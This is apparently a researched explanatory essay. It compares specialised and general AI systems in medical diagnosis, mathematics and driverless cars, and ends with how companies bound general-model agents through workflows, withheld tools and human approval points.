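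The journalists Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported in STAT in 2018 on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one example, the system suggested giving a hypothetical lung cancer patient with severe bleeding a drug that can cause severe bleeding. The hospital said the example came from testing. The documents also showed that specialists had trained the system largely on invented cases, which include only the complications their writers think of. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer.

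Many studies of Watson measured how often it agreed with local doctors. Agreement was 93% for breast cancer at a hospital in Bengaluru. A study in China found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer but only 12% for stomach cancer, for which Chinese doctors often used different treatments from American ones. These figures are weak evidence about the quality of Watson's advice, because Watson may be right when it disagrees with a doctor, and nobody compared patient outcomes under the two sets of advice. They do show that a system built around one hospital's preferences could be a poor match for practice elsewhere. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

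Watson's failure is weak evidence about narrow AI today, since it came before modern language models. But a model with far more knowledge would still need information about which drugs the local hospital stocks and what the patient wants.

### General models as diagnosticians

Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses general models to diagnose patients' conditions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the original version and the benchmark used to test it, SDBench, which is based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The diagnostician sees a short summary and then asks questions or orders tests. A language model holds the case file and releases only what the diagnostician requests. Each test has an estimated price. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

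MAI-DxO makes a general model play a panel of doctors. One role keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another chooses tests. Others argue against the leading diagnosis, track the cost and check the work. On its own, OpenAI's o3 model was 78.6% accurate and spent an average of $7,850 on tests per case. With the panel, it reached 79.9% for $2,397, or 85.5% for $7,184. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

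The study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 used newer models and gave the doctors reference materials. On the very hard cases, MAI-DxO was right in 83% and the doctors in 36%. On more typical cases from an emergency department, the figures were 80% and 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

MAI-DxO combines the knowledge of general models with a procedure specific to diagnosis. Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that the panel added more. Сизов also points out that hospitals normally give such hard cases to specialists or teams, whereas the physicians in the comparison were generalists working alone. The 36% therefore understates what a good hospital would achieve.

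Simulated cases also remove much of what makes medicine open-ended. Each hard case had a diagnosis that doctors had already confirmed and thought worth publishing. None of the patients was healthy, so the cases could not show how often the system would send a well person for unnecessary tests. The gatekeeper answered every question clearly and immediately, and in the 2025 version it made up plausible results for tests that the original doctors had never ordered. A real patient may forget a symptom, refuse a biopsy or get worse while waiting for a scan. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish effects on patients, and Microsoft plans a hospital study.

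Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center got somewhat closer to clinical practice by using the records of real emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. No one had rewritten the records as puzzles, so they were as messy as hospital records usually are. But the model worked only from text, so it could not see how ill a patient looked and depended on what the staff had written down.

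Together, the two studies are strong evidence that general models can diagnose difficult cases. They are weaker evidence of reliability than the mammography trial, which measured what happened after the AI influenced care.

### Why breadth can help with a narrow job

One of the emergency patients had inflammation around the heart. The model read the records and suggested that the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, might explain it. The model was right, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). A system built only to interpret heart scans could have found the inflammation, but it would not have connected it with lupus. MYCIN failed with its cholera patient for a similar reason.

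Broad training is most valuable for rare cases. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 may provide too few examples to train a specialised system, but textbooks and case reports describe it, and a general model has probably been trained on them. A general model may also be able to combine two common facts that don't appear together in any training example.

Broad training may also make some narrow skills easier to learn. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied this with an artificial task. A small neural network receives 64 random binary digits and four switches. Each switch stands for a different hidden set of four digits. When one switch is on, the network has to determine whether its set contains an odd or even number of ones. When all four are on, it has to do the same for all 16 digits combined.

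The 16-digit problem is very hard to learn directly because even someone who knows 15 of the digits has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the four small problems can combine their answers, since the total is odd exactly when an odd number of the four sets have odd totals.

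The researchers trained 40 networks on only the large problem, which was the one they cared about, and none had learned it after two billion examples. They trained another 40 on a mixture of the large problem and the four small ones, with only a fifth of the examples coming from the large problem. Of these, 27 learned the large problem within the same limit, most of them after fewer than 200 million examples.

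Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in real work. The small problems were also exact components of the large one, so the result doesn't imply that training a model on Roman history would make it better at medicine. The researchers add that driverless cars don't need training on a large body of text as language models do. Still, the experiment shows that training only on a narrow skill is not always the most efficient way to teach it.

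### Specialised and general models on the same task

Doctors and companies have often trained general language models further on medical text, hoping to improve them for medical use. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared several of these medical models with the general models they were built from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, since a prompt tuned for one can put the other at a disadvantage. When the models were given three worked examples, the medical version was significantly better in 12% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38%. The rest were statistical ties. The models are now old, but the results are a warning that a model described as specialised may be no better than a general one.

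A 2025 test on images gave the opposite result. In *Is ChatGPT-5 Ready for Mammogram VQA?*, Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's general model GPT-5 on public collections of mammograms. It did better than earlier general models, but its sensitivity of 63.5% and specificity of 52.3% were well below those of human experts. At that specificity, nearly half of the women without cancer would get a false alarm, compared with 1.5% in the Swedish trial. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the collections contain a different mix of cases from normal screening, and newer general models may be much better. Still, the gap was very large for a task with plentiful training images and a fixed question.

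Specialised systems can quickly lose their lead over general ones, as happened in mathematics. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. In 2025, a version of the general Gemini model solved five of the six new problems and scored 35. It worked in ordinary language and finished within the 4.5 hours that contestants get. However, Google had given this version extra training in mathematical reasoning and some advice on Olympiad problems.

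AlphaProof's one remaining advantage over Gemini was that a proof checker could verify its proofs, whereas human graders had to read Gemini's. A user who needed certainty might have preferred AlphaProof, even though it was the weaker system. But this advantage came from the checker, and general models can also write proofs that a checker can verify.

Simple specialised programs can still beat general agents at jobs that look open-ended, as a rule-based program did at running a simulated company. The comparisons therefore don't support an overall ranking. A specialised system tends to do well when it has many examples of a stable task, and a general one when the next case may call for knowledge that nobody thought to include. For both kinds, the best evidence of reliability comes from tests under the conditions in which the system will be used.

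### Cost, inspection and approval

A buyer may prefer a narrow system even if a general one is equally accurate. A general coding assistant has a lot of knowledge about cooking and history that it never uses, and the buyer pays to run the whole system. Michaud and colleagues also argue that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous abilities and be easier to understand and verify.

Shrinking a general model is one way to get these benefits without losing those of broad training. Michaud and colleagues tried pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, and distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Pruning tended to work better. But skills often overlap inside a network. Even after the researchers had pruned a network as far as they could while keeping a chosen skill, they could often recover part of a skill they had meant to remove. Extra training that pushed the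 network to use fewer of its parts separated the skills much more cleanly. A company that sells a narrowed model should therefore test whether the unwanted abilities are gone.

A specialised system is not necessarily easy to inspect. KataGo's code and network are public, yet researchers found its weakness with rings only after they built a program to look for it. Epic's alarm used a fairly simple statistical formula, but it was proprietary, so outsiders could judge it only by its results. However, a narrow task reliably gives outside testers a clear question to answer, such as how many patients with sepsis the alarm missed.

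Regulators depend on a system having a defined use. In the United States, the maker of a medical device states its intended use, and the Food and Drug Administration judges the evidence for that use. In 2018, the agency authorised IDx-DR, the first device to detect diabetic retinopathy without a doctor interpreting the image. In a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the device correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and 90% of those without it. The authorisation covered one model of camera and adults aged 22 or over with diabetes. It excluded several groups, including people who had already had laser treatment or eye surgery.

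These conditions make an open clinic more like a bounded environment, because staff send the excluded patients to a specialist. A company could seek approval for a general model in the same way, one use at a time, but it would have to stop doctors from using the model for anything else. It would also have to decide what happens when the model changes. Approval based on a trial assumes that the device in the clinic behaves like the one in the trial, but companies replace their general models every few months.

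## What do driverless cars show about a narrow job on open roads?

Driving is the best-measured example of a single job in an open environment. American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to a federal regulator, and police forces have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades. By June 2026, cars from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is enough to compare them with human drivers on most kinds of crash, but not yet on fatal ones.

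### The operating domain

Nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. Developers state an operating domain, the conditions in which they designed the system to work, such as place, weather, speed and type of road. On the scale engineers use, a Level 4 car does all the driving without a person ready to take over, but only inside its domain. The domain limits when the car can drive itself, much as the conditions on a medical device's approval limit how the device can be used.

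Waymo expanded its driverless service in stages. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). Its driverless mileage grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to about 40 million in 2024, all on ordinary streets. Waymo didn't offer the public freeway rides until November 2025, and its main cities get hardly any snow. The cars also keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026).

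Waymo runs trials on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads before carrying passengers somewhere new (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). This caution makes sense because a perfect record in dry Phoenix does not show how a car handles ice. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) therefore compares the cars with human drivers separately for each domain.

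An operating domain limits where and when a driverless car may drive, but not what other people do there. A mapped street on a dry afternoon can still contain a fallen cyclist, a film crew or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

### Stopping and asking for help

A Level 4 car has to cope with trouble by itself, usually by stopping or pulling over. Waymo's cars can also send a question to a member of staff, who looks at the scene through the car's cameras and replies, but the software still does the driving. This is remote assistance, unlike remote driving, in which a distant person controls the steering and brakes. Waymo says that remote assistance helped it expand safely, and that an outside audit found its programme in line with good practice. The federal crash reports do not distinguish remote assistance from remote driving, as Teoh and colleagues point out, so outsiders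 cannot tell how much of any company's record depends on its staff.

Asking staff for help works well when cars run into difficulty at different times. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions, blocking streets. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked staff to confirm it was safe to go, and so many asked at once that replies came late.

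Staff who answer questions from driverless cars can quickly fall behind when many cars need help at once. Suppose 20 staff look after 1,000 cars and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team can give 40 answers a minute. If each car normally asks once an hour, the staff get only about 17 questions a minute. If a power cut then makes every car ask after each five minutes of driving, the staff can still answer only 40 cars a minute. Each car therefore gets an answer once every 25 minutes, driving for five of them and standing still for the other 20.

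In San Francisco, the cars recognised the dark signals, and the staff could answer the cars' requests. No single part had failed, but the parts worked badly together because Waymo had sized its support for separate problems, and a power cut gives every car the same problem at once. Waymo said it would make the cars send fewer requests during power cuts.

### Separate modules or one network

The traditional design for a driverless car decomposes driving into separate modules. A perception module turns sensor readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A prediction module estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, and a planning module chooses a path. Engineers can test each module alone. They can count the pedestrians that perception misses, measure how far predicted positions are from real ones, and run the planner through thousands of simulated junctions.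 When a car brakes for a plastic bag, engineers can usually tell from its logs which module was responsible.

This design is weakest where one module passes information to the next. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The perception software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. At each change, the prediction software discarded her earlier positions, so it did not recognize that she was crossing the road. The designers had also made no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, a situation any driver could have told them to include, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

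In the other design, called end-to-end driving, developers train one network to go directly from camera images to a path for the car, largely by having it imitate human drivers. They do not have to sort the world into vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles in advance, so details that such a list would leave out, such as a cyclist's wobble, can still affect the path. However, testers have fewer intermediate results to check, and engineers cannot correct one rule without retraining the network that also handles the rest of the driving.

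Errors in imitation can also compound. One mistake can put the car somewhere the human drivers the network learned from never went, such as halfway out of its lane, where the network may keep making mistakes. If the network makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps, and mistakes don't lead to others, we can expect about εT mistakes in a trip. In the worst case, a mistake at step t causes another at each of the T − t steps after it, and the expected total is about εT²/2. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of this form in 2010. For a network that errs once in 10,000 steps and makes ten decisions a second, the expected number of mistakes in a minute of driving could range from 0.06 to about 18. Developers reduce the problem by letting the network drive in simulation and training it to recover from the situations it gets into.

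Tesla switched to the end-to-end design in early 2024, when it replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code in its driving software. Its cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's also use radar, detailed maps and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Waymo began with separate modules, but the system it described in December 2025 combines the two designs. Waymo trains a large model as a whole, but the model still produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads along the way, which keeps some of the measurement points of the old design. The system also adds separate software in the car to check each proposed path.

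The mixture should avoid some of the losses where the system's parts connect. Because developers can train the whole system for the final result, it should also help with self-defeating improvements like those Wu, Guo and colleagues produced in detectors for cars and pedestrians. But we can't tell from the two companies' safety records which design is better, because the companies use different sensors in different places and only one of them publishes enough data.

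### How many miles would be enough?

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million.

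Measuring the death rate of driverless cars takes more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. To know the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, researchers would need to observe about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would take about 8.8 billion miles. The most experienced developer at the time had driven about 1.3 million miles, Paddock said in remarks quoted by GlobalSpec. She and Kalra concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

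*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates in the billions of miles for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. The figure of 275 million miles doesn't depend on it. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that nobody puts a car on the road without earlier evidence that it is safe, so miles driven should add to that evidence instead of replacing it. The contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

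In practice, researchers got answers sooner by studying less severe crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that studying these crashes takes fewer miles because they happen more often, and that a large difference between two crash rates shows up sooner than a small one. Kalra and Paddock's largest mileage figures were for detecting or measuring modest differences, but Waymo went on to report larger differences.

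### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest comparison covers its driverless miles up to June 2026. The counts below follow from its published percentages. The intervals reflect only random variation in Waymo's count, with the human rate taken as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
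| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The figures include crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at junctions, 96% fewer than the 404 expected. Rear-end crashes were only 48% below the expected number and made up nearly half of the crashes that still happened. Waymo cannot prevent all of these, because a careful car can still be hit from behind.

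The figures for human drivers come from police records for the places where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because the regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This adjustment is open to question, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, and the airbag comparison does not use it.

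Teoh and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion. They read reports of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (interval 60% to 75%). Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

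The size of the benefit depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo is compared with, especially in San Francisco. Waymo's weighting gives a human rate there of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues used police records for the whole urban area, including Oakland and other nearby places, and got 1.27. Both methods show a large reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, 90% with Waymo's and 76% with Teoh and colleagues'. Their method also shows 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Waymo's comparison is closer to where its cars drive, but Teoh and colleagues' is simpler and leaves a company less room to choose.

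Critics also object to comparing driverless cars with the average human driver. Streetsblog USA (2026) considers that bar far too low, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance claims address part of the objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap, though a comparison with good drivers is still missing.

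Many of the cars are also empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Waymo points out that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the seat. The airbag reduction is as large as the injury reduction, so this reply is convincing. But empty miles also add traffic. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If each passenger mile takes two miles of driving, the 82% reduction per mile driven becomes about 64% per passenger mile, compared with a private car that never drives empty.

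The data do not yet show whether Waymo has fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's mileage. If Waymo's true rate were the same, it would still have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so only a count of one or none would be convincing evidence of a lower rate. That count would include crashes that others caused. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

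### Failures that crash rates can miss

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, its usual response to such an impact, and dragged her about 20 feet. One part of the system had failed by misclassifying the collision, but much of the harm came from how that mistake combined with a response that is sensible after a minor bump.

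Cruise recalled 950 cars. It told the regulator that the dangerous response might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only a few million miles without a driver, so that driving was unlikely to have revealed the problem. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging, and General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

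Waymo's cars also had trouble with a much more ordinary situation, a stopped school bus. American drivers must stop when a school bus shows its flashing red lights and stop sign. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around the front of a stopped bus. The company said the bus had partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving, so that the car could not detect the lights or the sign. Austin's school district counted 19 violations by late November, some after Waymo had changed its software. In December, the company recalled 3,067 cars.

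The software failed to apply the rule for stopped school buses correctly, at least once in combination with a blocked view. The main problem was not an unforeseen situation, since every driving instructor covers stopped buses. A narrower operating domain would have been a simple precaution. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo declined.

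In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle, that the car had braked from 17 to under 6 miles an hour, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. If so, no part of the system failed, but 17 miles an hour may still have been too fast beside a school when children were arriving. That question concerns the domain and its speed limits.

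Freeways caused the largest problem of 2026. In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars after several had driven into closed construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* notes that some had passed ramp closure signs. Even after the changes that followed, three more cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing freeway traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", Paoletto reports.

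Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. It had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Later that month it issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, one because they could enter closed freeway lanes and the other because they could fail to stay stopped when police used hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes and was still working on a remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

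Waymo's cars could not reliably recognise freeway closures, so allowing them on freeways made their domain too wide. Withdrawing from freeways corrects the domain immediately, while engineers work on recognising closures. Waymo cannot exclude hand signals in the same way, because police officers can direct traffic on any street, and avoiding them all would mean closing the service.

None of this contradicts Waymo's crash figures. The comparison excludes freeways, and passing a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash. A low crash rate shows that Waymo's cars rarely hurt people on city streets, but regulators have to measure separately whether the cars obey cones, signs and police officers.

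### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's service is newer, and the company has published much less about it. The service started in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Results from that period measure the car and the observer together. Using earlier data from San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as Uber drivers, but this is weak evidence of how the software would have done alone.

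Tesla began removing the observers in January 2026. In September it started carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the vehicle meets safety standards (NHTSA, 2026). In October the regulator began assessing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. NHTSA (2026) lists three videos as the petitioner's evidence and no crashes. If the accusation is correct, part of the system has failed, since school speed limits are posted and apply at known times. The regulator has not yet decided whether to investigate further.

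*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter highly critical of Tesla, argues that crashes by the company's robotaxis are rising faster than their miles and counts five interventions by remote operators. It makes a similar case about the driver-assistance software in privately owned Teslas, which requires an attentive human driver. In those cars, non-highway crashes in which an airbag opened rose by 186% in a year, to 414 in the first nine months of 2026. City driving also grew from 36% to 42% of the miles, so harder roads, rather than worse software, may explain some of the increase. Neither set of figures supports a fair comparison with Waymo.

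Tesla's limited disclosure is a bigger obstacle to judging its robotaxis' safety than a shortage of miles. Human drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles in the IIHS data. By the rule of three, some 740,000 miles without such a crash would show that a fleet was at least as good on this measure. Tesla has about 1,000 robotaxis, according to NHTSA. If each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover that distance in just over a week. A few crashes would lengthen the test, but only to weeks or months. Outsiders could do the calculation if Tesla published its driverless mileage and full crash descriptions by place and month.

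### What the developers managed to bound

Waymo could choose its cities, roads and weather, and limit its cars to a few actions, such as driving on, stopping, pulling over or asking for help. But it could not list in advance everything people would do in front of the cars, or every temporary rule that construction workers and police officers would set with cones and gestures.

The cars became much safer than human drivers on city streets without a complete list of the situations they might meet, probably because one response, slowing down and avoiding the object, works in many unlisted situations. A car can do this without identifying the object as tumbleweed or styrofoam. But it also has to recognize that a row of cones closes one lane and not the next, or that an officer's raised hand overrides a green light, and no similar all-purpose response covers those cases. Braking can also be the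 wrong response, as the stalled cars in San Francisco showed.

In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. It took 11 years to open a driverless service to the public in one favourable city and about 16 to offer freeway rides, which Waymo withdrew a year later. That pace fits Brooks's law, but Waymo's cars were already causing far fewer injuries than human drivers while many special cases remained unsolved.

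## How do companies put bounds around general models, and do the bounds hold?

Waymo could take its cars off freeways, but it could not stop police officers from directing traffic by hand. Similarly, companies that use general AI models have little control over what customers write, but they can choose which job the model does, which tools it has and when a person must approve its work. They therefore usually compromise by giving a general model a narrow job. The same model may answer a bank's customers and review a software company's code, with different bounds for each job.

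### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and calls the model at particular points. An agent chooses its own steps, usually in a loop of acting, reading the result and deciding what to do next.

The shop could handle refunds with a workflow or an agent. In a workflow, code would fetch the order, the model would sort the message into one of eight kinds, code would compare the purchase date with the refund policy, and the model would draft a reply. An agent would receive the inbox, the policy and some tools, and decide which steps to take. The workflow would check whether the same customer wrote yesterday only if a programmer had included that step. The agent might check without being told to, but it might also refund the same order twice.

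Anthropic recommends the simplest arrangement that works, which is often a single call to a model with relevant documents attached. It suggests workflows for well-defined tasks, and agents for problems where nobody can predict how many steps they will take. A system can also mix the two, as when code fixes the overall structure of a programming job but one model decides how to divide it into subtasks for several others.

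*Building an internal agent* describes how an engineer at the financial technology company Imprint came to a similar view through experience. The engineer was initially convinced that a model with tools could handle workflows of any complexity. The engineer still thinks this is possible, but found that ordinary software solves some problems more simply, cheaply and quickly. Imprint's system now supports both approaches.

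### How the bounds work

The firmest way to bound a model is to withhold a tool. If the shop's system has no way to issue refunds, no customer can talk it into issuing one. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of this bound, based on interviews with 20 teams whose agents serve real users. One team's agent investigates faults in live software and writes bug reports, but only engineers can change anything. Another team gives its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, so the agent can't open files that the employee couldn't.

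Agents that have to make changes can make them on a copy first. Several of the teams had software check the agent's changes against fixed rules before the changes reached the live system. These checks suit any rule a programmer can state exactly, such as a maximum refund.

A well-designed tool can also prevent a mistake instead of catching it. While building a coding agent, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the model gave wrong file locations after it had moved to another folder. The tools accepted locations relative to the current folder, so the engineers changed them to require full locations, which the model then used without mistakes.

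Instructions in a prompt are a weaker bound because the model may not follow them. The car-wash tests showed that an instruction that works in a short prompt can fail in a long one. If a prompt tells the shop's system never to refund more than £50, the model may still attempt a larger refund, but code can block it.

At an approval point, the agent stops until a person has checked its work. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on a 100-step job, and a person reviews the work after every ten steps. Suppose also that the person never rejects correct work, and that the agent redoes any set of ten steps the person rejects.

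| Share of faulty stretches the reviewer catches | Chance that the finished job is correct |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

In this calculation, the quality of the review matters more than how often it happens. With a reviewer who catches 90% of faulty work, the job would still come out right 85% of the time with a single review at the end. But the agent would need an average of 2.3 attempts at the whole job, instead of redoing about one stretch of ten steps. In practice, people also find mistakes more easily in ten steps than in 100, and a review at the end may come too late to stop the agent from sending the wrong email.

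Companies can save reviewers' time by sending them only some cases. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied use a second model to score how confident it is in each answer. Experts review the answers with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The sample can reveal mistakes that both models make. If a system produces 1,000 high-scoring answers a day, 1% of them are wrong, and experts check 50, they will find a mistake about every two days. They would miss most of the mistakes, but could estimate the error rate after a few months.

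### What companies had deployed

Pan and colleagues also surveyed 306 people who build agents, between July and October 2025. Their main results cover the 86 systems in production or pilot use, although each question had fewer than 86 answers. Of 60 systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Slightly more than half of the systems mainly served a company's own employees, who can more easily spot and report mistakes.

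The interviewed teams were similarly cautious, and 16 of the 20 used structured workflows. One system, which helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but cannot change the order. Only one team let an agent explore without such limits, and it did so in an isolated environment with automated checks.

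Of the 31 respondents who answered the question about evaluation, 74% used human judgement, the most common method, while 52% used another model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Pan and colleagues describe these systems as relying primarily on people, but respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% figure doesn't measure how much of the checking people did.

Reliability was the main difficulty. "Core technical performance" was the top priority for 38% of survey respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The technical category also includes robustness and the ability to serve more users, so the survey alone doesn't isolate reliability. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark for their system. The insurance team learned about some mistakes only when they caused financial losses or delayed a patient's approval. Another team kept old models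 running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break a working system.

Tightly bounded agents were still useful. In interviews, teams reported that agents taking minutes to respond were about ten times as fast as people doing the same work. Many of these agents ran in the background, so nobody had to wait for them.

The sample has serious limits because Pan and colleagues recruited people largely through their own professional networks and Berkeley-connected events, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. From chance alone, the true figures could be anywhere from about 57% to 80% for the ten-step limit and from 59% to 90% for human evaluation. The researchers advise against treating the reported figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

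The survey's main results leave out systems that never reached users. Those may include many tightly bounded agents that failed, so the survey cannot show that bounds made the others succeed. It shows what teams with working systems chose to do, and the interviews give their reasons.

### Have the bounds loosened?

The teams in that study used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, whose time horizons were far shorter than the working week the best models can now manage. We might therefore expect companies to allow many more steps between reviews. Research prototypes in the 2025 survey already took more steps than deployed systems. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that teams reduce autonomy when they deploy a system, but some of the prototypes may also have been early versions of less restricted products.

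In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies about AI in software development and found that many companies remained cautious. They placed each company on a six-level scale by its most advanced use in production, excluding experiments.

| Level | Use of AI | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Employees use their own tools | 0 |
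| 1 | The company provides assistants | 7 |
| 2 | Agents do specific, bounded tasks | 4 |
| 3 | People direct several agents that share out subtasks | 1 |
| 4 | Agents build complete software from a general request | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rebuild software themselves | 0 |

Four of the companies had more advanced experiments that they had not put into normal use. At one company, which must follow safety regulations, several agents worked together to identify how a product might malfunction, rate the severity of each problem and produce a table of safety requirements. Rules for such work require the company to document a tool's weaknesses, which it could not do for a system that may give different answers to the same question.

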